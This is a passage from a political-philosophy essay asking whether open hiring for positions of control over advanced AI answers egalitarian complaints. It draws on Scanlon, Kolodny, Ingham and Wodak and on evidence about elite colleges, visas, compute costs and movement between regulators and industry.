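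The third claim concerns people who might have become good candidates. A girl with a gift for statistics may have gone to a school that barely taught the subject. Scanlon suggests that society owes every child conditions good enough to find out what she can do and to decide what to pursue. Society need not match everything that rich parents buy, provided that selectors can tell an applicant's potential from the effects of better schooling. He thinks he can often do this when he reads applications to study philosophy. If selectors can't, what a poor child needs depends on what rich children get, and the standard becomes much harder to meet. The harder standard seems likely to apply to a safety committee, since it recruits people late in their careers, when early advantages have had decades to grow.

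Scanlon also warns against telling the disappointed person that she should have tried harder. Her lack of effort can weaken her complaint only if others gave her good conditions in which to choose. Her lack of effort is also not a moral failing; the translator, for example, may have preferred languages to risk assessment.

Suppose all three of Scanlon's claims are true of the seat. The translator then knows why someone else holds the seat and she does not, but her main objection was that anybody should have this much power over her while she has none over them. Only the first claim bears on that objection, and it concerns the reasons for having the committee and the limits on its power, not the contest for seats. Scanlon describes equality of opportunity as "not a justification for inequality but an independent requirement" on inequalities that have some other justification.

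The economist James Buchanan, as quoted by Scanlon, holds that when there is only "one game in town", everyone must have a fair chance of playing. A defender of openness might apply this principle to advanced AI, which may be becoming such a game. But the principle concerns how the rules should treat players. Most people affected by these systems never compete for a board seat, and the winners' decisions still affect them.

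Founders have a harder time passing the test than committee members do. Scanlon notes that the law lets people get rich by starting companies, and that this may be justified if it promotes economic development and excludes nobody on irrelevant grounds. That argument would at most justify a founder's fortune, and permanent voting control over a system that a billion people use needs a separate justification.

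### A fairly chosen ruler

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an extreme case to show how much hierarchy is compatible with equality of opportunity. A country advertises the post of autocrat, accepts applications from everybody and appoints the best-qualified candidate. This satisfies formal equality of opportunity. If the country also gave every child an excellent education, it could satisfy Rawls's stronger standard. Its people would still have no way to refuse the autocrat's orders or remove him. Sharp observes that even electing an absolute monarch would not make the monarch his social equal.

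*Representative Democracy and Social Equality* (Sean Ingham, 2021) discusses a harsher example from Elizabeth Anderson, in which everyone on a plantation enters a fair lottery to become overseer. The losers do gang labour under the winner's "comprehensive and arbitrary rule". Everyone had an equal chance, but the losers' situation is still appalling. Ingham concludes that selecting officials fairly cannot be enough to make them and the people under them social equals.

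It is fair to reply that nobody at an AI company has the powers of an overseer. The translator can ignore the system in the evening, and nobody will beat her for it. This reply relies on the company's power being narrow and on her being able to get away from it. Both are tempering factors on Kolodny's own list, but they would help her just as much if the company's posts were hereditary.

An overseer who inherits the job is worse than one who has the same power but wins it by lot, because inheritance also implies that one family was born to command and the rest to obey. Giving everyone a fair chance at the job removes that insult, but it doesn't shorten the working day or give anyone a right to leave.

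Another reply is that people accept their position if they could have competed for power and chose not to. Viehoff's discussion of peonage counts against this. Under peonage, people pay off debts by selling themselves into temporary slavery, and society treats them as slaves while it lasts. The debtor had some control over his fate, but Viehoff still calls his society a caste society. If choosing peonage does not make the debtor the equal of free men, the translator does not accept a low rank merely by not applying for a job in California.

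### When the winners deserve to win

A fair contest may even widen the gap in regard, which is one of the gaps that Kolodny worries about. But merited admiration is harmless in itself. Viehoff imagines a school that publishes a ranking of its pupils every term and expects them to congratulate those at the top. He sees no hierarchy of status there, because the praise is for the performance. There would be one if the best pupils could make others obey them or carry their belongings.

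Wolff doubts that people limit their admiration so neatly to the skill that earned it. Once a community knows that John is an excellent doctor, it may listen more carefully to his political views and offer him one of the better seats at a public event. Wolff calls this overspill, and he finds it in movements that began with good reasons for having an elite. W. E. B. Du Bois proposed that a "talented tenth" should lead black Americans to emancipation, and later worried that such leaders would acquire wealth for themselves instead. Overspill seems especially likely with AI executives. Governments and journalists already ask them about jobs, schools and war, though skill in building a model is a poor qualification for answering.

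Openness can make this worse. The heir to a family company knows that he inherited it, and so does everyone else. Someone who has beaten the whole world in a fair competition has a better excuse for thinking himself wise, and the losers have less reason to doubt it. Michael Young coined the word "meritocracy" for roughly this kind of society and meant his 1958 book, *The Rise of the Meritocracy*, as a warning.

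Still, any sensible way of filling a difficult job involves judging that some people would do it better. Ingham points out that voters make this judgement at every election, and that we should hope they do. It becomes dangerous when people go from judging someone better at drafting policy to judging them more important. Opening the contest to everyone does not by itself prevent this, but fixed terms and a narrow remit can help. Scanlon's modest idea of merit could also help, if winners and losers believed it.

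### The warriors' examination

In 1962, the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a society that shows how a formally open contest can still shut people out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, a hereditary warrior class rules the society, and reformers replace inheritance with an examination in military skill that any young adult may take. Only the children of the rich pass, because everybody else is too badly fed to develop the strength and skill required. The same families stay in charge even though the examiners are honest and the rules exclude nobody.

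Society can correct this gradually by handing out food, offering poor children scholarships to military academies, and sending a coach to every village. Each step gives the excluded less reason to say they never had a chance, although rich families can still keep horses and hire private fencing tutors. Rawls's standard requires society to cancel those advantages too. For a post in AI, the equivalent of a good diet might be a doctorate, a work visa or a friend with money to invest.

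Once the repair is complete, a gifted peasant's child has the same prospects as a gifted warrior's child, but the warriors still rule. Ryan Cox's *Democracy and Social Equality* discusses a story of Kolodny's in which the warriors are ascetics who administer society with perfect justice and take no more than their share. Kolodny thinks they still obviously occupy a higher position. Combining the two stories gives a ruling class that anybody can join and that never abuses its power. If the people it rules still have a complaint, which Cox questions, neither closed entry nor selfishness explains it.

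### Four hundred posts and four billion people

Suppose 400 posts carry serious control over advanced AI systems that affect 4 billion adults. Each term lasts five years and nobody serves twice, so 3,200 people hold a post over a 40-year working life. Rawls's standard would give better chances to the talented and willing, but assume, in favor of the openness reply, that everyone is equally talented and willing and so has the same chance. The alternative is a closed system in which only 40,000 well-connected people have any chance.

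| | Open only to 40,000 insiders | Open to all 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| People in office at any time | 400 | 400 |
| An insider's chance of ever holding a post | 8 per cent | 1 in 1.25 million |
| An outsider's chance of ever holding a post | None | 1 in 1.25 million |
| People who never hold a post | 3,999,996,800 | 3,999,996,800 |

The reform is a large loss for insiders and an almost imperceptible gain for any particular outsider. Averaged over everyone, the 400 posts come to about two minutes in office per person, compared with 40 years under other people's decisions. Nobody can say any longer that people like the outsiders are unfit for the work, and some officeholders will come from their countries and have lived as they do. But those who never get a post still have the same number of people above them, with the same powers.

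Whether a fair chance to hold power answers the complaint depends on the size of the group. In a club with 40 members and a new chair every year, each member can expect to be chair once in 40 years. Someone who dislikes this year's decisions knows that her turn is coming, and this year's chair knows it too. Equal opportunity in the club amounts to taking turns, which makes the members equals over time. But giving each of 4 billion people one year in office over the same 40 years would take 100 million posts.

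If we look only at equality, we miss this difference between the club and the world, because people have equal chances of office whether those chances are all 1 in 40, all 1 in 1.25 million or all zero. *Having Enough of a Say* argues similarly that if equality were all that mattered in elections, giving nobody a vote would be as good as giving everyone one.

A defender of openness can reply that a single vote also carries very little power. Ingham measures a person's power over a decision by the difference her choice makes to the probability of the outcome. Suppose she and two others vote by majority, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. A proposal then passes with probability 3/4 if she supports it and 1/4 if she opposes it, so her power is 1/2. Among 4 billion such voters, one person's power would be about 1 in 79,000. In an election that leaned even slightly to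 one side, it would be far smaller.

Even if each vote has little effect on its own, a vote is better than a chance of office because everyone has one at the same time, and together the voters can dismiss the person in office. A chance of office gives the four billion unsuccessful applicants no such power.

### A chance of office and a say over its holder

Viehoff draws the same distinction for a single voter. If she must register before she can vote, then at registration she has an opportunity to acquire influence, but no influence yet. An open post also gives the translator only an opportunity, and a much worse one, since applying for a seat doesn't guarantee getting it the way registering guarantees a vote. Viehoff adds that whether someone who fails to register can complain about having no vote is a further moral question. A defender of openness could say that she can't, but this would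 be more persuasive if most people who applied for seats got them.

Ingham poses a dilemma for the view that equal opportunity for office is enough. If equal opportunity means that equally motivated citizens have equal prospects, even an ideal representative democracy fails to provide it, because elections favour people with charisma, good looks and a gift for speeches. If it means Rawls's standard, which allows for differences in talent, a state that chose its lawmakers by examination and promotion could meet it as easily as a democracy, even though its citizens never voted for anyone. Neither reading explains what democracy adds. In *What Could Justify Representative Democracy*, Landa and Pevnick (2018) argue that equality does not itself justify representative democracy, but gives a reason to prefer forms of it that combine one person, one vote with equal opportunity for office.

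These writers all doubt that a fair contest is enough, but they disagree about what else equality requires. Kolodny thinks it requires an equal opportunity to influence those in power. He compares voters who have this opportunity to clients, who do not become inferior to the lawyers they hire. Ingham replies that voters delegate power mainly in a metaphorical sense, since they cannot decline to have a government. He imagines a slave whose late owner's will lets him choose his next owner from a list. This slave delegates power in the same sense but remains a slave.

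Ingham is concerned with arbitrary power. He defines someone's power as arbitrary unless the constraints on it lead everyone to expect that she will set her personal preferences aside. He describes a workers' cooperative whose manager alone assigns tasks and fills vacancies. Her colleagues know the criteria she must follow, and they review her decisions at the end of the year. If she has favoured her friends, she loses both the job and her membership. The other workers have much less power than she does, but they have no reason to flatter her.

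A safety committee set up this way would work under published criteria for halting a release, have its decisions reviewed by outsiders and face real penalties for ignoring the criteria. Those measures would help the translator even if she had no chance of a seat, while an open call without them would not narrow the members' discretion. But the cooperative's workers also wrote the criteria. If a company's founders wrote them for the safety committee, the founders would be constraining everyone except themselves.

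Daniel Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, asks for more than Kolodny does. Australia let its First Nations citizens vote in federal elections from 1962, but until 1983 it exempted them from the duty to enrol that other citizens had. National turnout was about 95 per cent, but by many accounts it was significantly lower among First Nations citizens. Wodak argues that they had no less opportunity to influence elections than anyone else, but were politically unequal because the state had arranged for them to actually exert less influence. He concludes that a state must treat its citizens as equal coauthors of the law, which means caring about how much influence they actually have.

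Wodak's next variation on the example bears directly on the openness reply. Suppose the state had chosen at random which citizens would have no duty to vote. Those citizens could not complain of discrimination, since everyone ran the same risk, but Wodak thinks they could still complain of political inequality. If so, an equal chance of belonging to the more influential group does not excuse that group's greater influence.

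The philosopher Harry Brighouse gives the best-known argument on the other side. He asks why it should matter if Julian, who loves public life, has more influence than Sandy, who would rather hone his psychic talents. The translator may be more like Sandy. Wodak answers that political equality is about how the state treats Julian and Sandy, and that the state should not encourage one to take part while ignoring the other. This demand applies to states, and a company does not make law, so showing that a developer owes its users coauthorship of its rules would take a further argument.

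Cox, by contrast, denies that unequal power is enough to make anyone inferior. In his example, a society's faulty voting machines double-count the votes of everyone whose name begins with N to Z. Nobody knows, and every result is the same as it would have been with working machines. Half the citizens have more power than the other half, but it would be odd to call them superiors. Cox concludes that inequalities of power threaten social equality because powerful people can use them to extract deference, such as bowing and currying favour.

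The translator never meets the executives, so they extract no deference from her. They may well extract it from people who depend on them more directly, such as suppliers or ministers hoping for a new data centre, and a fair contest would not prevent that. But the voting machines are a poor model for AI companies. The fault in those machines was secret and changed nothing, whereas everyone knows who runs these companies, and their decisions change what millions of people can do. Cox accepts that the example does not defeat Kolodny's full view, which also considers how people are disposed to use their power, and he relies on further cases to do so.

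Of these writers, Viehoff gives the openness reply the most support. He thinks that friends must have equal power, but that equal status in a society only requires unequal power to have the right justification. *Social Equality and Democratic Authority* argues that neither the comparison with friendship nor a basic objection to unequal power can support an equal political say on its own, so Viehoff is not alone in his caution about requiring equal power. But openness is not the justification he has in mind. For example, people make way for doctors with flashing lights because patients need them quickly. An open medical school helps to show that society has no other motive, but if patients did not need the doctors to hurry, admitting more kinds of students would not justify making others give way.

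Two further replies treat an equal chance as a kind of influence. One draws on lottery voting, which Saunders (2010) proposes in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* to separate political equality from majority rule. Everyone votes, and a single ballot drawn at random decides the matter. If an equal chance to decide can count as political equality there, perhaps it can in an open competition for office. But lottery voting gives everyone a new chance with each decision, while the winner of a five-year seat makes hundreds of decisions before anyone else has another chance at it.

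The other reply is that competition benefits people who never compete. *On the Egalitarian Value of Electoral Democracy* argues that electoral competition gives politicians an incentive to equalise what it calls cooperative power, because candidates have to win over people who will never run for office. This is plausible for elections, because the public picks the winner. Applicants for a seat on an AI company's board have to impress the existing directors, so their incentive is to serve the directors rather than the public. If the company's users chose among the applicants, the translator would gain some influence, but it would come from her vote rather than from her chance of winning a seat.

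### The versions that survive

A fair chance at a post does not by itself remove the complaint of people who never hold one. So the most ambitious version of the openness reply is false, however fairly companies recruit.

On a weaker version of this view, openness counts for something alongside other factors. This is right, but a 1 in 1.25 million chance of power accounts for very little of the benefit. Most of it comes from removing a separate wrong, the public message that some people are unfit to decide. That wrong matters a good deal to a gifted engineer whom selectors ignore because of her sex or nationality, and opening the post answers her complaint almost completely.

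Openness also matters as one necessary condition in a larger justification, which is the role Scanlon and Wolff give it. In the driving examiner example, if only examiners' children could become examiners, learners would have a new and serious objection, even if the job's purpose, the standard form and the learners' votes stayed the same. Similarly, a safety committee with a clear purpose, narrow powers and outside review would still be at fault if it recruited only its members' friends.

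The version based on taking turns also works, but only for small groups with short terms. A research team of 20 that rotated the job of approving its experiments could truthfully tell each member that she would soon be in charge, but no developer could truthfully tell its users the same.

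## Who can actually get into these positions?

Scanlon and Wolff hold that openness is one condition of justified power, and AI companies and governments partly meet it. Frontier developers keep their strategies private but advertise their job openings, as Denain and Hutcheson observe in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). Suppose the translator in Lisbon has a 16-year-old daughter who is exceptionally good at mathematics and would like to help decide how these systems behave. She can read the same careers pages as a 16-year-old in Palo Alto, but whether she has the same prospects depends on the next 20 or 30 years of her life.

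### Rare skill

A doctorate in computer science, mathematics or physics is a common preparation for research at a frontier developer. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that most people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States do so at public universities, and that nearly half are not US citizens. China produces more of these doctorates than the United States does, and its numbers are growing faster. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of researchers with papers at the leading AI conference NeurIPS in 2022, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States. Many of these researchers had therefore moved to the United States to study or work.

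Once the daughter reaches an American graduate school, her choice of adviser may matter too. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, studied 1,757 AI graduates of leading US doctoral programmes and added surveys and interviews. An adviser's ties to industry were more strongly associated with internships for immigrant students than for Americans, and internships were a common way into the top AI firms. The association could partly reflect ambition, since ambitious students may seek out well-connected advisers. It still suggests that two equally able students can have different prospects because only one has an adviser with industry ties.

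A doctorate is not strictly necessary. Chris Olah, one of the seven co-founders who control Anthropic's general shareholder vote, has no university degree. But few people belong to either of the groups Dario Amodei named in November 2024 when, according to Contrary Research, he said the company had "focused on senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast".

Pay shows how scarce the developers think these people are. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described companies using very high salaries and strict non-compete agreements to keep elite researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The developers can afford such pay. In May 2026, *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, put annual revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic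 and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Developers are probably paying in part for knowledge of how a rival trains its models, which nobody can learn at a university.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, but this may not lower the barrier to these positions. The daughter can already build software at home that would once have taken her years of practice, but insiders use the same tools on a much larger scale and at their employer's expense. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. When AI can write the code, the scarce skill is knowing which experiment to run and noticing when a result is wrong. People learn that mostly by running large experiments, which takes computing power that few institutions outside the companies own.

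AI may also remove some of the junior jobs in which people used to learn. Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent in 2024 while the number of older developers grew, according to *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a digest of Stanford University's annual survey by the newsletter AI to ROI. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could explain part of that fall. Still, a company that gives its junior work to AI leaves beginners fewer chances to develop the judgement it wants from senior staff. For now, AI seems to be changing which skills people need more than it is reducing the level of skill required.

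### People who already know each other

In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed that two of its own technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and he joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant agreement. In 2021 the Amodeis founded Anthropic with five others who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became one of the first five trustees who were to oversee Anthropic. Each of the other four had worked for Open Philanthropy or GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, or had led an organisation that one of the two funded.

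Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties itself, and they are not evidence of wrongdoing. Few people worried about advanced AI in 2017, so it is unsurprising that those who did knew each other, and that some shared houses or married. Anthropic's later trustees, who include a former chair of the Federal Reserve, come from a wider but still prominent circle.

Researchers also move among a small group of companies. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists publicly reported moves among seven developers, many of them to Meta when it recruited heavily in the summer of 2025. The list leaves out anyone who arrived from elsewhere, so it does not show whether these companies are closed to outsiders.

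The leading developers do not publish how many of their hires were referred by employees, but evidence from other industries suggests that referrals help. Stephen Burks and colleagues studied nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology and found that the firms were more likely to hire referred applicants, although referred and unreferred applicants had similar skills. Referred workers were also less likely to quit, and those in high technology produced more patents. Firms therefore have good reasons to favour referrals, but an applicant who knows nobody at an AI developer can lose out to equally skilled applicants with contacts there.

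Networks often start to form at university. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) examines the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight Ivy League colleges plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Fewer than one American in 200 attends one of them, but an earlier working paper by Chetty and colleagues reports that these colleges' former students make up more than a tenth of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, a quarter of US senators and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the previous half-century. Altman and Dario Amodei attended Stanford as undergraduates, Zuckerberg went to Harvard and Musk to the University of Pennsylvania. Page and Brin took their first degrees at public universities but met as doctoral students at Stanford.

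Such figures don't show that the colleges make any difference, since talented people might succeed wherever they studied. To find out, Chetty and colleagues linked admissions records from several colleges to test scores and to the tax records of students and their parents. They then compared applicants whom a college admitted from its waiting list with those it rejected from the same list. This comparison is fair only if the college chose among them for reasons unrelated to their later prospects, such as an orchestra's need for an oboist. If the college had picked the more promising applicants, other colleges would probably have preferred them too, but the economists found that they didn't.

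Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by about half, nearly doubled their chance of attending an elite graduate school, and almost tripled their chance of working at a prestigious firm. It had only a small effect on average earnings, so these colleges seem to matter mainly for reaching the very top, where positions of control are.

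Children from the richest 1 per cent of families are more than twice as likely to attend elite private colleges as middle-class children with similar test scores. Two-thirds of that gap comes from higher admission rates. Chetty and colleagues estimate that, in a class of 1,650, about 114 students from these families would not be there if colleges admitted them at the same rate as middle-class applicants with the same scores. Nearly half of the admissions advantage comes from preferences for the children of former students. The rest comes from recruiting athletes and from ratings for things like leadership and extracurricular activities, which favour applicants from private schools. None of these three factors predicts greater success after college, whereas test scores and academic ratings do. Flagship public universities give rich applicants no such advantage.

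The study did not cover AI companies, and its results for waiting-list applicants may not hold for everyone. But it explains how a selector at a frontier developer could treat all applicants alike and still favour the rich by giving weight to a Stanford degree.

Social sorting would continue even if colleges stopped favouring rich applicants. In *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, the philosopher Dan Threet imagines a society without snobbery or discrimination, where people tend to fall in love with those they meet often. People who train for important jobs meet in class and at work, so they tend to marry each other. They also live near each other and make friends through their colleagues. Over time, some groups come to have far more powerful friends than others, although nobody has done anything wrong. Threet points out that a justification for the important jobs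 does not also justify the extra advantages that go to the friends of the people who hold them.

Threet suggests that a society could respond by mixing its schools and neighbourhoods, or by making powerful friends less useful. He does not think it should tell people whom to befriend, so he accepts that some inequality may remain. He calls the result fair relational equality, provided that society has done everything it can without violating such liberties and that the remaining hierarchy is not profound. Freedom of association protects the Amodeis' friendships and their choice of housemates. Choosing a trustee is different because the trustee helps decide who runs a company that affects millions of strangers, and freedom of association gives no one a reason to choose that person from among friends.

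### The price of a rival company

Someone who cannot join a frontier developer is legally free to start one, but the most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 run in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That is less than Dario Amodei expected in 2024, when he predicted that models would soon cost up to $10 billion, according to The Decoder.

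But a founder needs much more than the price of one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. Companies also need computing power to serve their customers, and the larger figures below include that cost.

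| Company and period | What the money paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | Computing for research and development | $141 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | Computing for research and development | $216 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Computing for research and development | About $5 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Computing to train its models | About $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All computing and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion |
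| OpenAI, 2026 | All computing (planned) | About $50 billion |

OpenAI's 2024 figure and the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from Denain and Wu. Epoch AI based Anthropic's 2025 figure on press reports. OpenAI's planned spending appears in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*.

Following the leading AI companies costs far less than being one of them. A later company can copy methods that others have already tested, or train on the outputs of a leading model, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing through more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. By October 2026, Z.ai's newest model could match the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Even so, almost no one can afford $141 million, and a founder who spent it would control only her own company's model, not the other systems people use.

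Few founders put up this money themselves. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors, by Mowshowitz's count. It did so while losing money. Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. Anthropic also borrows through other companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind its data centres and chips. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover much of the lenders' possible loss on the chips, and Google gave similar support for the buildings. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the chip loan, which Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5 per cent on a smaller part that lacks this support and ranks lower for repayment.

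A founder needs the trust of investors and suppliers more than she needs savings. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had both held senior posts at OpenAI when they left to start companies. Sutskever's company raised $1 billion within months, when it had about ten employees, and Murati's raised $2 billion before it had released a product. Investors may have judged both of them correctly, but an unknown mathematician with an equally good idea would struggle to get a meeting, so raising capital depends partly on whom a founder knows. DeepSeek is an exception, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could draw on his own hedge fund.

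### Passports, visas and clearances

Citizenship rules are a further barrier to government jobs for most people these systems affect. US federal agencies mostly hire US citizens and the European Commission mostly hires EU citizens, which leaves out about nine in ten people in the world. A gifted EU citizen could apply in Brussels, but an equally gifted Nigerian or Filipino generally could not apply to either employer.

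This violates even the weakest version of equal opportunity in the Stanford Encyclopedia's list, which only requires that no law keep anybody out. A defender could answer that citizens owe equal opportunity only to one another. Rawls, for example, designed his principle for a single society. But the complaint in the openness reply also applies to people abroad. A user in Manila works every day under rules that people in California wrote, and American officials can affect which models reach her. Openness can make that power less objectionable to her only if the positions are open to her.

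Private companies hire many foreigners, but a foreigner needs a visa to work at their American headquarters. The usual one for skilled workers is the H-1B. Congress limits new H-1B visas for ordinary companies to 85,000 a year, and far more people apply. For the 2026 fiscal year, the government drew about 120,000 of 344,000 eligible registrations at random, allowing for people who would drop out. Since February 2026, a Department of Homeland Security rule has weighted the draw by wage level, which gives better-paid applicants better odds. In September 2025, President Trump also added a $100,000 payment for many new applicants from abroad. A frontier developer can easily pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but a small charity that studies AI safety may not be able to.

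The United States also offers a visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which has no annual limit. Applicants can qualify with evidence such as prizes, published research or a high salary, so it suits people who have already succeeded. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* notes that the United States outspends every other country on AI but now finds it harder to attract the best researchers. Some people avoid needing a US visa by working in a developer's office in London, Dublin or Zurich, though its top executives mostly work in California.

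The United States normally grants security clearances only to citizens, and investigators consider whether an applicant's relatives or property abroad could expose her to pressure. These rules have a purpose, because officials who test whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon need classified information. But a foreign-born researcher who becomes a citizen may wait longer for clearance than a colleague with no family overseas.

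None of this has kept immigrants as a group out of top positions. Musk was born in South Africa, Pichai in India and Murati in Albania. Fry and Glennon describe immigrants, particularly from poorer Asian countries, as central to America's frontier firms. They also warn that the route depends on relationships that are easy to disrupt.

### Moving between regulator and industry

Public bodies compete with AI companies for the same people and pay much less. The ordinary US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. Anthropic has advertised research jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000, not including shares. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 65 per cent of new AI doctorates from North American universities went into industry in 2021, and fewer than 1 per cent went into government.

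A public salary of £145,000 would be very high for the translator, but a researcher who accepts it instead of a job at a developer may give up more than a million dollars a year. People who have already made money at a developer can best afford to do this. Others take a public job for a few years and then use the experience to get a well-paid job at a developer. As a result, the people who examine the companies have often worked for them or will soon do so.

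Several people have moved between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano was an Anthropic trustee, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) in 2024, and later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, left in 2025 and then joined Anthropic. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung both worked at OpenAI before taking senior posts at the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, whose government created the British institute, later became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the money to charity. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI before he became President Trump's science adviser.

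These careers do not show how common such moves are or whether they affect anyone's decisions. There is some evidence from banking, where David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits better with banks paying for people who understand strict rules than with banks rewarding leniency. An AI company might similarly hire a former official because she knows what regulators look for.

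If a regulator's best candidates are people who have worked at a frontier developer, someone the developers never hired is also less likely to get a post supervising them. This is true whether or not the former employees are lenient as regulators.

### How modest barriers multiply

Suppose two girls are equally talented at mathematics and equally determined to reach a senior position. One grows up in a rich family in California, and the other is the translator's daughter. The figures in the table are invented. Each is the chance of passing one stage for someone who has passed all the earlier ones.

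| Stage | Girl in California | Translator's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the right training | 80% | 50% |
| Gets a first job at or near a frontier developer | 50% | 30% |
| Has the legal right to take the senior post | 100% | 60% |
| Becomes known to the people who fill it | 50% | 25% |
| Wins the post once they consider her | 10% | 10% |
| **Passes every stage** | **2%** | **0.225%** |

The last stage is fair, and at each of the others the Californian has at most twice the daughter's chance of getting through. But these ratios multiply, so the Californian is almost nine times as likely to end up in the post (1.6 × 1.67 × 1.67 × 2 ≈ 8.9).

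Removing only one barrier would still leave a large gap. If the people filling the post were as likely to hear of the daughter as of the Californian, her chance would double to 0.45 per cent, but the Californian would still be more than four times as likely to succeed. If instead citizenship and visas stopped mattering, the Californian would be more than five times as likely to succeed.

Real barriers also overlap. A doctorate from Stanford might bring the daughter both a first job and influential friends, which would make her later chances better than those in the table. Multiplying the population average for each barrier would miss this and exaggerate the disadvantage. But if she doesn't get into Stanford, she may miss out on both the job and the friends.

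The ninefold gap comes from invented numbers, so the real gap may be different. But the evidence on elite colleges, referrals and citizenship shows that people of the same ability have unequal chances at some stages, which is enough to make premise 4 false on Rawls's reading. On the formal reading, the premise is true of many staff jobs in the companies, at least for people who can get permission to work, but false of most top positions, because nobody invites applications for them.

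### Judging risk and choosing values

Unequal prospects are easier to defend when a barrier tests something the work needs, as training requirements often do. Someone who checks whether a model could help a terrorist make a virus has to understand virology, and hiring a less able person to make access fairer would put everybody at risk. Referrals give employers some information about who will stay and do well, but on Chetty and colleagues' evidence, having a parent who attended the same college does not. Raising a billion dollars shows that a founder can persuade investors, which is useful in business but a poor test of whether she will treat users fairly. Citizenship may matter for secret work, but it has little to do with whether someone can interpret the results of a safety test.

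The case for restricting entry is strongest for technical posts, because few people can do the work, training more takes years, and mistakes hurt people who had no part in the choice. Even Threet, who wants citizens to make important decisions together as equals, accepts that expertise may justify greater influence on some matters.

Knowing how a model works does not settle what it ought to do. Suppose testers estimate that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 10 million people, and that it would also help doctors save 5,000 lives. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths, so on a simple count the company should release it. Specialists can argue about whether the estimates are right, but someone also has to decide whether to expose 10 million people to a small risk so that 5,000 patients can live, and a doctorate in machine learning confers no special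 authority on that question. The political scientist Robert Dahl similarly argued in 1985 that decisions about nuclear weapons involved moral judgements that technical experts were no better qualified to make than other citizens.

One objection is that moral expertise exists too. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have an advantage because they are trained in argument and have time to think about ethics. This is a reason to include philosophers like Anthropic's Amanda Askell among those who draft a model's rules, but a weaker reason to let them decide the rules, because well-trained philosophers disagree about many things, including how to weigh lives against risks.

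A harder objection is that technical and moral judgements can't be fully separated. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A tester who reports that a model is safe has made such a decision. The company could reduce the problem by asking her for probabilities and letting others decide how much risk is acceptable. But somebody still has to choose which dangers to test for, and a team of biologists will probably think of viruses before it thinks of the harm a bad translation could do in an immigration court.

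Many positions of control combine both kinds of judgement. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", according to its prospectus, and such knowledge should help them pick competent directors. But the trust exists to help the company balance its investors' interests against everyone else's, and knowledge of national security is little help in deciding how much profit to give up for the sake of users in Lisbon. The translator has relevant knowledge, such as how the system has changed her trade and which of its mistakes her clients fail to notice, but a selection process designed to find experts in AI safety would exclude her.

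## How far could open hiring widen the field?

The translator's daughter faces some barriers that no single employer controls, such as visa quotas and the price of computing power. Employers could change others quickly, because they decide where to advertise a post, which qualifications to demand and whose recommendation to trust. Open hiring is a collective name for such changes. They lower different barriers, and an employer can adopt one without the rest.

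| Measure | What the employer does | Barrier it could lower |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising every post | Publishes each vacancy and its criteria, including senior ones | Hearing of a post only through contacts |
| Dropping degree requirements | Considers people without a particular degree | The cost of university, and unequal admission to it |
| Work-sample tests | Sets applicants a piece of the actual work | A CV without famous colleges or employers |
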